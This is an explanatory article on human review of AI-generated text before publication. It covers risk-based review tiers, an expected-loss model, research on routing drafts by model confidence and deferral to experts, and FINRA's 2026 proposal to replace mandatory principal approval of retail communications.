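# Human approval of AI-generated content before publication, and the tiered review of high-risk categories

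## Sorting content into review tiers, with the arithmetic

Many firms, and some regulators, require a person to approve AI-generated text before anyone publishes or sends it. This step, known as an approval gate, holds each draft until a named person approves, changes or rejects it, but it does not determine how closely that person reads. A reviewer who spends ten minutes each on a product recall notice and a reminder about office parking gives too much time to the reminder and probably too little to the recall. Many organisations therefore sort drafts into review tiers, each with a set level of review, so that reviewers spend most of their time on the drafts where an error would do the most damage.

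### What decides the tier

Most sorting schemes start from the standard definition of risk as likelihood multiplied by impact. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) uses this definition in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which is guidance for firms that deploy AI agents (systems that take actions as well as write text). The framework's impact factors include the domain's tolerance for error, the agent's access to sensitive data and the reversibility of its actions. Its likelihood factors include the complexity of the task and the agent's freedom in carrying it out.

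Four criteria help assess the potential impact of an error in text awaiting publication. Severity is how much one error harms a person who relies on it, and a wrong dose does more harm than a wrong opening time. Reach is the number of people who will see the error before anyone corrects it. Reversibility is the chance of undoing the damage. The vulnerability of the audience matters because patients, children or people in debt may be less likely to spot a mistake and less able to cope with its effects.

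Novelty and reliability affect how likely an error is. A draft that restates approved wording has little room for error, whereas a new comparison or figure hasn't been checked before. Boston Consulting Group's *AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model* (2026) also uses novelty, along with risk and readiness, to sort proposed uses of AI into four tiers. The generator's reliability should mean its past error rate on the type of content being reviewed, since a good average across all content can hide a bad record on one type. FINRA, the self-regulator for US brokers, has its own risk factors.

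Reversibility probably deserves more weight in publishing than in most office software. IMDA lists sending communications as an irreversible action, along with permanently deleting data and making payments. It contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, whose mistakes are easy to undo, with one that emails people outside the organisation. A web page is only partly reversible, because the publisher can correct an error but not help a reader who has already acted on it.

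Canada's federal government bases its levels on the same idea. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in April 2024, sets four impact levels for systems that make or support administrative decisions. Level I decisions tend to have brief, reversible effects, and Level IV decisions have irreversible, perpetual ones. A department may let the system decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Running a system requires no special approval at the two lower levels, approval from the department's deputy head at Level III, and approval from the Treasury Board at Level IV.

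### Three tiers, and how a draft moves between them

A common arrangement has three tiers. In full expert review, a specialist checks the whole draft against its sources and then signs off, releasing it on the record and taking responsibility for it. In light review, a trained generalist spends a few minutes checking fixed points such as names, figures and required warnings. In the lowest tier, drafts are published immediately, and a reviewer later reads a sample of them. The sample can show how many errors are being published and prompt corrections, but no one approves the individual drafts before they are published.

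Dayos, an enterprise software company whose case IMDA includes, uses a tiered scheme like this for internal IT requests. The company scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets and status inquiries, without an engineer, and a designated reviewer audits a cross-section of them biweekly. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, but a qualified engineer must sign off before anything runs. People alone handle the remaining 10%, including security changes.

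The case study reports savings in licence costs but no error rates, so it is evidence that a firm can operate such a scheme but doesn't show what the scheme catches. Dayos accepts after-the-fact audits in its lowest tier because every action there is reversible, which is often not true of publishing.

Who assigns the tier matters as much as the criteria, because someone with a deadline has a reason to choose a lighter tier. One remedy is to classify types of content before any draft is waiting. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire produces a score that determines the impact level. Safeguards the department adopts afterward do not lower the level, and only a new assessment with updated information can change it. This rule prevents a team from calling its content low-risk because a reviewer will check it, then dropping the reviewer because the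 content is low-risk. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2024 version of the tool also recommends that a multi-disciplinary team fill in the questionnaire. For published content, the equivalent would be an editor or marketer, a subject expert, and someone from legal or compliance.

Classifying content in advance requires rules for escalating drafts that do not fit their type. IMDA advises organisations to require human approval for unusual behaviour as well as for fixed categories of action. One of its cases is CodeBuddy, a coding assistant from the Chinese technology company Tencent. CodeBuddy can require fresh approval for a command that looks suspicious, even when the user has already approved commands of that pattern. A publisher can apply the same principle to templates by moving a draft out of the light tier if it adds a claim that is not in the approved template. Other sensible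 triggers are a figure without a source, a named individual, a reader's complaint, or a change of model version. An error found in the after-release sample should prompt the publisher to question the whole category as well as the one text.

IMDA advises denying an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. For an approval gate, this means holding the draft until someone can review it.

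### Calculating the loss and the hours

Two formulas make the trade-off explicit. The first gives the expected loss from the errors that get out:

Expected loss = sum over tiers of N × p × c × (1 − r × s)

N is the number of drafts in the tier, p is the share of drafts that contain an error (counting at most one per draft), and c is the cost of one error that reaches the public. r is the share of drafts that someone reviews, and s, the catch rate, is the share of real errors in those drafts that the reviewer finds and deals with. Review therefore stops r × s of all errors, and the share of residual errors, those that remain after review, is 1 − r × s.

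The other formula is a limit on time:

Review time = sum over tiers of N × r × t, which may not exceed the hours available

Here t is the time one review takes. An organisation can lower its loss by reviewing more drafts or by reviewing each one for longer, and both use the same reviewing hours.

In an invented example, an organisation produces 1,000 drafts a week. Of these, 100 are high-risk and contain 10 errors in total, each of which would cause a loss of 100 units. The other 900 are low-risk and contain 40 errors in total, each of which would cause a loss of 1 unit. Without review, the weekly loss would be 1,040 units.

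Under uniform review, a reviewer spends 10 minutes on every draft and catches 70% of the errors. That takes 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours. The missed errors cause a loss of 10 × 100 × 0.3 = 300 units in the high-risk drafts and 40 × 1 × 0.3 = 12 in the low-risk drafts, for a total of 312.

Under tiered review, an expert with a catch rate of 0.9 spends 30 minutes on each high-risk draft. A reviewer with the old catch rate of 0.7 spends 10 minutes on each draft in a 10% sample of the low-risk ones. The high-risk drafts take 50 hours and the low-risk sample takes 15, for a total of 65 hours. The high-risk loss falls to 10 × 100 × 0.1 = 100, while the low-risk loss rises to 40 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.7) = 37.2. The total loss is about 137, less than half the loss under uniform review, and the reviewing takes well under half the time.

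| Scheme (invented figures) | Hours per week | Loss, high-risk drafts | Loss, low-risk drafts | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform review | 167 | 300 | 12 | 312 |
| Tiered review, correct sorting | 65 | 100 | 37 | 137 |
| Tiered review, a fifth of high-risk drafts misrouted | 55 | 266 | 37 | 303 |

The gain comes from spending review time where it prevents the most loss. Full review of one high-risk draft takes half an hour and prevents 0.1 × 100 × 0.9 = 9 units of loss, or 18 units an hour. Reviewing low-risk drafts prevents about 0.19 units an hour. The ratio is nearly a hundred to one, so only very large errors in the estimates of p and c would reverse the ranking.

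The table's last row shows the weak point of tiering, which is misrouting high-risk content into a tier meant for low-risk content. Suppose that a fifth of the high-risk drafts, containing 2 of the 10 errors, land in the sampled tier. The eight errors still under expert review produce an expected loss of 8 × 100 × 0.1 = 80 units, and the two misrouted errors produce 2 × 100 × 0.93 = 186. Adding the low-risk loss of 37 brings the total to about 303, which eliminates almost all the benefit of tiering. Each misrouted high-risk error adds 83 units to the expected loss, so tiering breaks even with uniform review when about 21% of these errors are misrouted.

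Reviewer hours fall from 65 to about 55 because the misrouted drafts no longer take up an expert's time, so a manager who watches workload would see nothing wrong.

The formula also understates losses in the lowest tier. It assumes that sampling prevents all the harm from every error it finds, which is true only if the sampling happens before release or a correction undoes all the harm. If the sampling happens after release and corrections undo nothing, the correctly sorted scheme loses 140 units instead of 137. With the same fifth of high-risk drafts misrouted, it loses 320, more than uniform review. A tier that relies on sampling after release is therefore a low-effort safeguard for trivial content, but it gives almost no protection when serious content is sent there by mistake.

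Mistakes in the other direction are much less serious. A low-risk draft that goes to full expert review takes 30 minutes instead of an average of one minute. In the example, the organisation could send about 210 low-risk drafts to full review by mistake each week before tiered review took as long as uniform review. On these figures, the higher tier is the better choice when nobody knows how risky a draft is. In the 2024 version of the Canadian questionnaire, by contrast, users must select the lowest-scoring option for any question they cannot answer, which tends to reduce oversight of the systems they know least about.

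The organisation can also use the hours that tiering saves to review more of the low tier, mainly to catch high-risk drafts put there by mistake. If it goes back to roughly 167 hours, a reviewer can read 78% of the low tier before release. The loss then falls only from 137 to 118 if the sorting was correct, but from 303 to 189 if a fifth of the high-risk drafts were misrouted.

An organisation can estimate p from past audits, c only roughly, and s by placing known mistakes in the queue and counting how many the reviewers find. Adding a second reviewer can raise s but takes more hours. The formula treats s as constant within each tier, although a tired reviewer with a long queue will catch a smaller share of mistakes than a fresh one.

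### Sorting by software

People can assign tiers by hand to a thousand drafts a week, but at a hundred thousand, software has to do most of the sorting. It can use written rules, trained classifiers or the generating model's own confidence.

Rules are the simplest to audit. A rule can send every draft that mentions a dose, a return on investment or a named person to full review, but it will miss the same claim in wording that whoever wrote it did not foresee. Smita Kurne, a consultant at Tata Consultancy, describes combining rules with text comparison in pharmaphorum's *Part 1*, an article on the review of drug companies' promotional material. Software first sorts content into pure localisations of globally approved material, adapted versions and new content. A pure localisation that passes mandatory checks could go to approval without manual review. For adapted content, a similarity score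 against the approved text marks the altered passages and helps decide how long the review should be. Kurne would keep a shortened manual review for all adapted content.

The proposal usefully directs reviewers to what is new. But similarity measures how much of a text has changed, and a small change can do as much harm as a large one. A draft in which "5 mg" has become "50 mg" is almost identical to the approved version. The score needs an accompanying rule that treats any change to a number, a negation or a safety statement as high-risk, however small. Kurne reports no test of the method.

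A classifier learns the sorting from labelled examples and handles new wording better, but its mistakes may not cancel out. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026) compared automated routers that choose how much help a language model should get on a reasoning problem. The routers' mistakes leaned towards too little or too much escalation, depending on the tier. The problems were puzzles rather than publications, but the finding is relevant because the loss formula weights the two kinds of mistake differently. A router with 90% accuracy is acceptable if its mistakes send content to a higher tier than it needs, but may be worse than no sorting if they send it to a lower one.

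The easiest signal to obtain is the model's own confidence. A developer can prompt the model for a confidence score, read the probabilities it assigned to its words, or generate the answer several times and count how often the versions agree. The system then releases high-confidence drafts and sends low-confidence ones to human reviewers. This works for errors the model makes with low confidence, but the sorting software can't distinguish an error made with full confidence from a correct answer. It sends that error to the tier with the least review, where a hurried reader has little reason to question fluent, assured text.

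Such errors are not rare. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, showed that models produce false answers with high certainty even when tests indicate that they have the correct knowledge. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured how this affects a review queue by putting questions about company filings to three small open models. Wang generated each answer again eight times and called it confident if all eight agreed with it. On FinQA, a set of questions that financial analysts wrote about the filings of large US companies, 15 to 23% of the confident answers were wrong. Confident errors made up nearly two-thirds of the errors by one of the models, Qwen3-8B.

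Wang then simulated a reviewer who can check 20% of the answers. Random selection would find about 20% of the errors, and the same share of the confident ones. Selecting answers by the models' output signals, such as word probabilities and the model's own verdict on whether its answer was true, found more errors overall. For Qwen3-8B, selecting by that verdict found 37%. But the same kinds of signal found only 7 to 25% of confident errors. The low end is well below chance because the ranking puts confident errors toward the end of the queue, which the reviewer doesn't reach. Selecting by a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, found 26 to 40% of them. Probes require access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide, and Wang's lost much of their accuracy when moved from one set of financial questions to another.

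The models in that study had 8 to 9 billion parameters, and the evidence so far gives only limited reason to expect the largest models to judge themselves better. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that self-reported confidence did not reliably separate correct answers from hallucinated ones. The models usually reported lower confidence in hallucinated answers, but that confidence was often still high.

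Giving the question to a separate judge model does not remove the problem. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), most of the specialised judges made 10 to 30% of their errors at a confidence of 0.9 or more, and the two GPT-6 models were clearly more overconfident than the specialised ones. Confidence was still somewhat informative for every model and every type of hallucination, so it is useful for ranking drafts but a poor basis for releasing them unread.

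Medical studies show the limits of sorting cases by a model's confidence when some errors matter more than others. *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* tested a language model that looks for medicines an older patient might stop taking, and let it pass low-confidence cases to human reviewers. The filtering improved only marginally, because the model's confidence never fell below 54% even when its recommendation was wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* applied the same idea to images of the digestive tract. When the software kept only the quarter of cases in which it was most confident, its accuracy rose from 68% to 85%. Yet it recognised only 61% of the abnormal cases in that quarter, and overall accuracy was high because it classified nearly all the normal ones correctly. An organisation that judges its lowest review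 tier by overall accuracy can likewise overlook the few serious errors it releases, because most of the text in that tier is harmless and correct.

### Deferring cases to people

Computer scientists use "deferral" to mean handing a case from a model to a human, and several 2026 studies examine which cases to defer when reviewers are scarce.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, treat the choice between releasing a model's answer and sending it to an expert as a queueing problem. When a query arrives, their rule compares the expected loss from each option. For release, this is the loss from an error multiplied by the chance that an answer at that confidence level is wrong. For expert review, it includes the expert's time and the added delay for every case behind it in the queue. The system defers to the expert only if release has the higher expected loss.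 As the queue grows, the loss from review rises, so the system releases answers that it would have held when the queue was shorter. Once the queue is full, it releases every new answer until a place opens.

That policy is reasonable for a help desk, but for high-risk content it conflicts with IMDA's advice to deny by default. In Saketos and colleagues' model, a deferred query waits for an expert, but all errors are weighted equally, and when the queue is full, another answer cannot be held back, however serious a mistake in it would be. An organisation could use a moving threshold to separate light review from sampling, and keep the threshold for the top tier fixed.

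The system learns whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. If a few lucky results make a confidence level appear reliable, the system stops deferring cases at that level, receives no further evidence about it, and can repeat the mistake indefinitely. To prevent this, the algorithm of Saketos and colleagues initially assumes an accuracy of zero for every confidence level, then uses a lower bound that rises only as completed reviews accumulate. They prove that in the worst case the total extra loss from this learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries, so the extra loss per query shrinks over time. In a tiered scheme, regular random sampling of released drafts serves the same purpose, because without it nobody would find out that the lowest tier had become unreliable.

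Past corrections can also replace the model's confidence as the sorting signal. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, tried this on a task from cancer research: deciding from a patient's record when one line of therapy, a numbered stage of treatment, ends and the next begins. Their method groups similar decisions and records how often clinicians overturned the model within each group. The estimated chance that a call is wrong is

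(calls overturned + 4 × prior estimate) ÷ (calls reviewed + 4)

where the prior estimate comes from how consistently clinicians have decided that pattern before. If the prior is 10% and clinicians have reviewed six such calls without overturning any, the estimate falls to 0.4 ÷ 10, or 4%. With few reviews the prior dominates, and with many the record does. The system multiplies the chances that each of a patient's calls is right, sends the patients with the lowest result to clinicians, and adds up the remaining doubt to estimate how many errors are left among the unreviewed.

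In simulations on 136 patients with multiple myeloma, clinicians using this method had to review 44.6% of the cohort to bring the share of patients with an uncorrected error down to 5%. Selecting cases by the model's stated confidence required reviewing 62.2%, and random selection 81.9%. An ideal selector that knew where the errors were would have required 29.8%. The method did better because errors clustered by type of decision. Decisions about switching to a different class of drug made up 62.6% of the total but only 5.4% of the errors, while decisions involving stem-cell transplants made up 8.7% of the total and 34% of the errors. The cohort was small, the test covered one disease and one model, and clinicians still had to review almost half the cases, but the clustering is encouraging for anyone who sorts by type of content. A log of reviewers' corrections, broken down by type, may be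 a better guide than the model's confidence score.

*Pinocchio* (2026), which presents a method for estimating a model's uncertainty, similarly reports that the least confident half of the answers to financial questions contained 83% of the errors. A three-tier system sends confident answers straight through, doubtful ones to a junior analyst and the most doubtful to a senior one. To reach 95% accuracy, people would still have to review 78 to 79% of the answers, so sorting saves a great deal of work only if an organisation can tolerate some errors. The study's estimated cost savings assume that a senior review costs $50 and a junior one $20.

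When software ranks the drafts, the loss formula should replace r, the share of drafts reviewed, with the share of errors that lie in the reviewed drafts, here 0.83 instead of 0.5. The catch rate still applies, so if reviewers find 70% of the errors put before them, reviewing that half stops 58% of all errors. The deferral studies mostly leave out the catch rate. Saketos and colleagues assume experts who are always right, Oni and colleagues treat the clinicians' decisions as correct, and Wang counts an error as caught once it reaches a reviewer. Their results are therefore upper limits on what the same sorting would achieve with real reviewers.

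Ranking content by how likely it is to be wrong may also be a mistake. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that limited review time should go where it removes the most harm. They score each answer by multiplying the chance that it is wrong, how readily a reviewer can fix it, and its impact, then dividing by the cost of the review. They tested the score on 720 answers built from financial tables and scientific claims, half of them with planted errors. When reviewers could check only 20% of the answers, ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value both left about 60% of the wrong answers unread, close to the minimum possible. After repairs, however, 88% of the wrong answers remained uncorrected under the risk ranking, compared with 72% under the value ranking, because reviewers using the value ranking saw more errors that they could correct from the evidence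 at hand.

Despite that gain, at the 20% budget the value ranking never sent reviewers a scope distortion, meaning an answer that claims more than its evidence supports, because the authors had rated such errors as hard to fix. Severity-weighted exposure went up. Their measure counts only repairs, but a reviewer at an approval gate can also reject a draft, and rejecting an overstated claim takes no more skill than spotting it. For high-risk content, the formula should therefore probably omit ease of repair and keep the chance of error, its severity and the review time.

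Nearly all this research consists of simulations on benchmark data. The best trial evidence for varying human review by machine score comes from breast cancer screening, where the software reads images and produces no text. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The software sent examinations with low or intermediate risk scores to one radiologist and those with high scores to two (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). About 90% went to a single reader (*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*). According to the systematic review, the AI-supported arm found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and required 44.2% less reading work.

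In the MASAI trial, the closest equivalent to residual errors is cancers that surface between two screening rounds. These were 12% less frequent with AI support. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes the difference as not statistically significant, though the trial set out only to show that the new method was no worse. The software also gave radiologists decision support, so the trial cannot separate the effect of that support from the effect of the sorting. Even in the lowest tier, a radiologist looked at every image before the woman got her result, which is more review than a sampled tier of published text receives.

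## Finance: approval by a registered principal

Organisations that sort their content into tiers usually decide for themselves which drafts a person must approve, but brokerage firms in the United States have less choice. Under Rule 2210 of FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, a supervisor at the firm must approve most material aimed at the general public before the firm uses it, whether a person or a machine wrote it. In July 2026 FINRA proposed dropping this requirement and letting each firm decide, according to risk, what needs approval in advance. With the proposal it published three years of figures on faults in material that a supervisor had already approved, which give some idea of how much faulty material gets through mandatory approval.

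### What a principal must approve

FINRA's rule *2210. Communications with the Public* divides a firm's written communications into three classes according to who receives them. Correspondence goes to 25 or fewer retail investors within any 30 calendar days. A retail communication goes to more than 25 in the same period. An institutional communication goes only to institutional investors, such as government bodies, larger employee benefit plans and other brokerage firms. Anyone who is not an institutional investor counts as a retail investor, whether or not they have an account at the firm. A firm may not treat a document as institutional if it has reason to believe someone will pass it on to retail investors.

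An appropriately qualified registered principal must approve each retail communication before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. A registered principal is someone at the firm who has passed FINRA's examinations for supervisors. For correspondence and institutional communications, the firm follows its own written procedures, which may allow some review after the material has gone out. If a firm doesn't review every institutional communication in advance, it must train its staff in the procedures, document the training, check that people follow the procedures and keep evidence of these steps.

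A firm can send a letter to up to 25 retail customers within a month without a principal having read it, but a principal must approve the letter first if the firm plans to send it to more.

The principal checks the piece against content standards that apply to all three classes. A communication must be fair and balanced, may not contain false, exaggerated or misleading claims, and may not leave out a material fact if the omission would mislead. With a few exceptions, it may not predict investment performance. The standard on omissions matters for machine-written drafts because a draft can be accurate in every sentence and still break the rule by describing a fund's returns without its risks.

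A principal does not have to approve retail communications that are posted on an online interactive forum, or that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services. The firm supervises both kinds as it would correspondence. A firm also does not need a principal's approval to reuse a communication that another firm has filed, if FINRA staff have written that it appears consistent with the standards and the second firm makes no material change. A supervisory analyst, who holds a specialist registration for the purpose, can approve investment research instead of a principal.

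The firm must keep a copy of each retail communication and record the dates of its use, the source of any chart or statistical table, the approving principal's name, and the date of approval. If no principal approved a piece before use, the firm must record who prepared or distributed it. The rule does not require the firm to record what the principal checked or how long the check took.

### Filing with FINRA

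Firms also file some material with FINRA's Advertising Regulation Department, whose staff review it and reply with a letter stating whether it meets the standards. When a firm must file depends on its record and on the product.

For one year after its membership takes effect, a new member firm must file material for websites, newspapers, broadcasts and other public media at least 10 business days before first use. FINRA can impose the same duty on an established firm that has departed from the standards. All firms must also file in advance any retail communication that concerns security futures, or that ranks or compares an investment fund using categories devised by the fund company or its affiliates. In those two cases, the firm must withhold the communication until it has made any changes FINRA's staff specify.

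Most other filings are due within 10 business days of first use. This deadline applies to retail communications that promote particular mutual funds, exchange-traded funds or other registered investment companies, and to material on certain partnerships, mortgage securities and structured products. A firm need not refile a communication if it makes no material change, or if it only updates the statistics in a template it has already filed. Much ordinary brokerage marketing requires no filing with FINRA, although FINRA staff can request any communication for a spot check.

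A principal must approve every piece before the firm files it with FINRA, even where an exception would otherwise apply. FINRA's staff review the piece after the principal does, so any problems they find are ones the principal let through.

### AI-generated text and chatbots

FINRA describes its rules as technologically neutral. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) explains that firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or AI generated them. A marketing email that a language model drafts for a thousand retail customers is a retail communication, and a principal must approve it like any other.

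Chatbots fit the scheme less easily. Under FINRA's guidance, a chatbot's messages may be correspondence, institutional communications or retail communications, depending on their nature. A reply to one customer looks like correspondence, but a standard answer given to hundreds of customers in a month looks more like a retail communication. The firm may not know which category applies until the conversations have taken place, and no principal can approve a live reply before the customer reads it.

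Personalised marketing raises a similar problem because the 25-investor threshold depends on counting the recipients of a communication. That is simple for a brochure but harder for 5,000 emails that a model has worded individually from one instruction. FINRA acknowledges that the approval requirement is hard to apply to AI-generated material, partly because the standard depends on how widely the firm distributes a text and whether the text recommends or promotes anything. The speed and volume of generation make the problem worse.

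FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, addresses AI tools more than individual texts. Its chapter *Communications with the Public* starts from the existing principle that material must be fair and balanced and must not mislead investors. Notice 26-14 cites the report for the view that generative AI tools can be part of a reasonably designed supervisory system if the firm vets, tests and monitors them. Firms may also consider company-wide governance that covers hallucinations, data protection and ongoing checks that a tool performs as expected.

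This approach allows AI to help write and review communications, but it doesn't transfer responsibility to the software. IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* quotes Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, who told a Bloomberg conference on AI in finance that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI". He advised keeping people in the loop where appropriate, and having employees who are accountable for the models and look at their results. His advice doesn't require those employees to approve each text, but the current rule requires a principal to do so.

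### The proposal to let firms choose

Notice 26-14, dated 9 July 2026, would instead have each firm write procedures, suited to its business, size and structure, that determine which categories of retail communication need a principal's approval before use. The procedures would have to be reasonably designed to ensure that the material meets the content standards, which would stay the same.

FINRA lists eight factors for a firm to consider, and describes the list as non-exhaustive:

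1. how complex the product or service is, and how familiar the firm or its representative is with it;
2. the qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the piece, including people who receive payment for the content or who endorse it;
3. whether the piece makes a recommendation or promotes the firm's own products or services;
4. whether it promotes something available through an affiliate or another outside company;
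5. whether it appears tailored to a particular audience or person;
6. whether it contains performance data, rankings or comparisons;
7. the medium and the method of distribution;
8. any history of problems that the firm or regulators have found in the firm's or representative's communications.

None of the eight factors is whether AI wrote the text. The closest is the preparer's qualifications, which makes more sense for a paid influencer than for a language model. FINRA suggests that, for AI-generated material, firms may consider the qualifications of the people who supervise, validate or review the tool. ICFDT, which issues credentials in derivatives trading and discloses that interest, supports the proposal but wants this factor tied to the reviewer of record. Its suggestion has practical merit because an examiner can check a named reviewer's qualifications.

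A firm that chose not to review everything in advance would have to train its staff in the procedures and document the training. It would also need surveillance and follow-up to make sure that staff followed the procedures, and evidence of this that it could show FINRA on request. These duties closely match the current standard for institutional communications, so FINRA would in effect be extending rules designed for professional investors to the general public, with the risk factors added.

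| Material | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retail communications | A principal approves each one before use | The firm's procedures determine which categories need approval before use |
| Interactive posts, and texts that neither recommend nor promote | The firm supervises them like correspondence | The same risk-based standard as other retail communications |
| Research reports for retail investors | A principal or supervisory analyst approves them before use | The same in substance |
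| Fund material with the fund company's own rankings or comparisons | The firm files at least 10 business days before use | The firm files within 10 business days of first use |
| A new firm's material for public media | Filing in advance for a year from the start of membership | Filing in advance for a year from the firm's first filing |

FINRA would still require a principal to approve a piece before the firm files it. But for material that firms file after use, a principal would no longer have to approve it before the public sees it. On a plain reading, a firm could put a fund advertisement in a category that needs no prior approval, run it for up to 10 business days, and have a principal approve it just before filing.

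FINRA argues for the change first on the grounds that many social media posts no longer fit neatly into the current rule's categories. The rule exempts interactive posts from prior approval but not static ones, which stay up and lack the immediacy of a conversation. Many posts are now both, since only the author can edit the text but anyone can comment on it or share it. FINRA also argues that the distinction is a poor measure of risk, because a financial influencer who is unqualified or has a conflict of interest is just as risky in a live discussion as in a static post.

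The argument about AI is mainly about principals' capacity to review. When software can produce retail communications quickly and in large numbers, requiring a principal to approve nearly all of them either delays them or leaves the principal less time for each. FINRA expects firms to spend less time on low-risk pieces and review high-risk ones more rigorously. It also reports that commenters think mandatory approval by a principal does not fit with extensive use of AI to supervise, review or approve communications.

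FINRA expects no material loss of investor protection, but it offers little evidence for that. It reports no fault rate for institutional communications, which firms already supervise under almost the same standard, or for interactive posts, which already do not need prior approval. The expected benefit also depends on what firms do with the time they save. They could examine their riskiest material more closely or employ fewer principals.

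### What the filings show about the existing gate

FINRA's staff reviewed 177,399 retail communications that firms had to file between January 2023 and December 2025. A principal must approve each communication before the firm files it, so the faults the staff found are ones that remained after human approval.

| Filings, 2023 to 2025 | Number | Noncompliant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed before first use | 4,501 | about 1,080 | 24% |
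| of these, from firms in their first year | 1,295 | 889 | 69% |
| of these, from all other firms | 3,206 | about 190 | about 6% |
| Filed after first use | 172,898 | about 17,300 | 10% |

The approximate numbers follow from FINRA's rounded percentages. In total, principals signed off on about 18,000 pieces that FINRA's staff then judged noncompliant.

The groups behind the 24% and the 10% differ in when FINRA saw the material, and in which firms and products they contain. A principal should have approved the material in both groups before use, so the figures do not compare material approved in advance with material published before approval.

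New firms account for most of the gap. They produced 29% of the filings made before use but 82% of the noncompliant ones. Without them, the noncompliance rate for material filed before use falls to about 6%, lower than the rate for material filed afterwards. Inexperience may explain the new firms' poor record, and FINRA takes their 69% noncompliance rate as a sign that first-year review is useful. But new firms must file everything they distribute widely, while established firms mostly file material about specified products, so the kind of material may explain some of the difference.

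Many new firms also file late or not at all. Of the 339 firms whose membership began in the period, only 153 filed anything under the first-year rule. About 60% of first-year filers waited at least 91 business days, so they missed a good part of their year of advance review by FINRA. Starting the year at the first filing would give late filers the full year of review. Given the 69% figure, this is probably the best-supported change in the notice.

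The figures support the change less strongly for fund rankings and comparisons. FINRA's staff found 176 of 1,315 such pieces noncompliant, or 13%, and FINRA calls the risk of later filing relatively small because the rate for all material filed before use was 24%. But first-year filings raise that rate. Fund material that firms already file after use is a better benchmark, and its noncompliance rate was somewhat lower than that of the rankings, at about 10% (14,479 of 150,295 pieces).

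Only about 59 rankings a year are faulty, but a misleading one could be public for about five weeks before the firm received FINRA's letter. A firm may take 10 business days to file, and in 2025 the staff took another 15 on average to review material filed after use. Under the current rule, the firm has to withhold the ranking until it has made the staff's changes.

None of this shows how many faults principals stopped. If p is the share of drafts that are faulty when they reach the principal, and s is the share of those that the principal catches, the faulty share after review is p × (1 − s), assuming that principals have faulty drafts corrected and not abandoned. A result of 10% could mean that 12.5% of drafts were faulty and principals caught a fifth of them, or that half were faulty and principals caught four-fifths. Abolishing the approval requirement would raise the faulty share from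 10% to 12.5% in the first case and to 50% in the second. FINRA's figures fit both cases, but the choice between the current rule and the proposal depends heavily on which is closer to the truth.

For new firms, the same formula does limit the share of faulty drafts that principals could have fully corrected. Even if every draft was faulty when it reached the principal, a residual rate of 69% would mean that principals fully corrected at most 31%. The limit would be higher if principals also rejected many drafts outright, which FINRA does not count. The measure is also strict, because a draft with five faults would still be noncompliant if the principal removed only four. Even so, it suggests that sign-off by a qualified person at an inexperienced firm gives little assurance that the material complies.

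The severity of the faults is also unknown. FINRA counts a filing as noncompliant if it breaks the rule in any way, substantive or technical. Its staff commonly raise false or misleading language, inadequate disclosure of risk and the presentation of performance, but the notice does not break the total down. The principal's approval may have served its main purpose if most of the 18,000 pieces had minor defects of form, but not if many overstated returns.

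The filed material is also an unusual sample. It excludes voluntary filings and the large body of marketing that firms never have to file, to which the proposal would also apply. Among filings after use, 87% concerned investment companies. The average firm made 299 filings over the three years, but the median firm made eight, so the less active half of the 593 filers contributed at most about 1.3% of the total. The 10% therefore mainly reflects a limited number of firms that file constantly and presumably know what FINRA's staff look for.

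FINRA also didn't record which pieces AI had generated. The period covers the years when firms began to use generative AI widely, but the notice doesn't give noncompliance rates by year, so the figures can't show whether principals miss more problems in AI-generated drafts. Firms could supply much of the missing information from their own logs by comparing how often principals changed or rejected AI-generated drafts and other drafts. FINRA asked commenters for any empirical data they had.

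### Reactions, and what has happened since September

Supporters of the proposal mostly argue that firms have limited capacity to review content. Mannello, a senior advertising supervision principal whose job involves approving communications, writes that firms should be able to focus review where it most benefits compliance and investors. Collins compares the volume of content that representatives and third parties can now create with the number of advertising compliance staff, and asks FINRA how a firm should document risk-based supervision. In a letter on a previous notice, SIFMA (2025), the securities industry's main trade association, had already asked for broader changes to the rule that would let firms use modern technology in investor communications, for instance to translate account documents.

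Gupta, who works in quantitative finance and model risk, argues in *Sarthak Gupta Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* that the debate should be about whether a firm can demonstrate control over the system that produces its communications, not about the choice between prior approval and risk-based supervision. This is persuasive for high-volume generation, because one faulty instruction or model update can put the same mistake into thousands of texts, and a principal who reads them one at a time will have difficulty seeing the pattern. But even a well-controlled system will produce some misleading texts, so there is good reason to have someone also read the texts about risky products.

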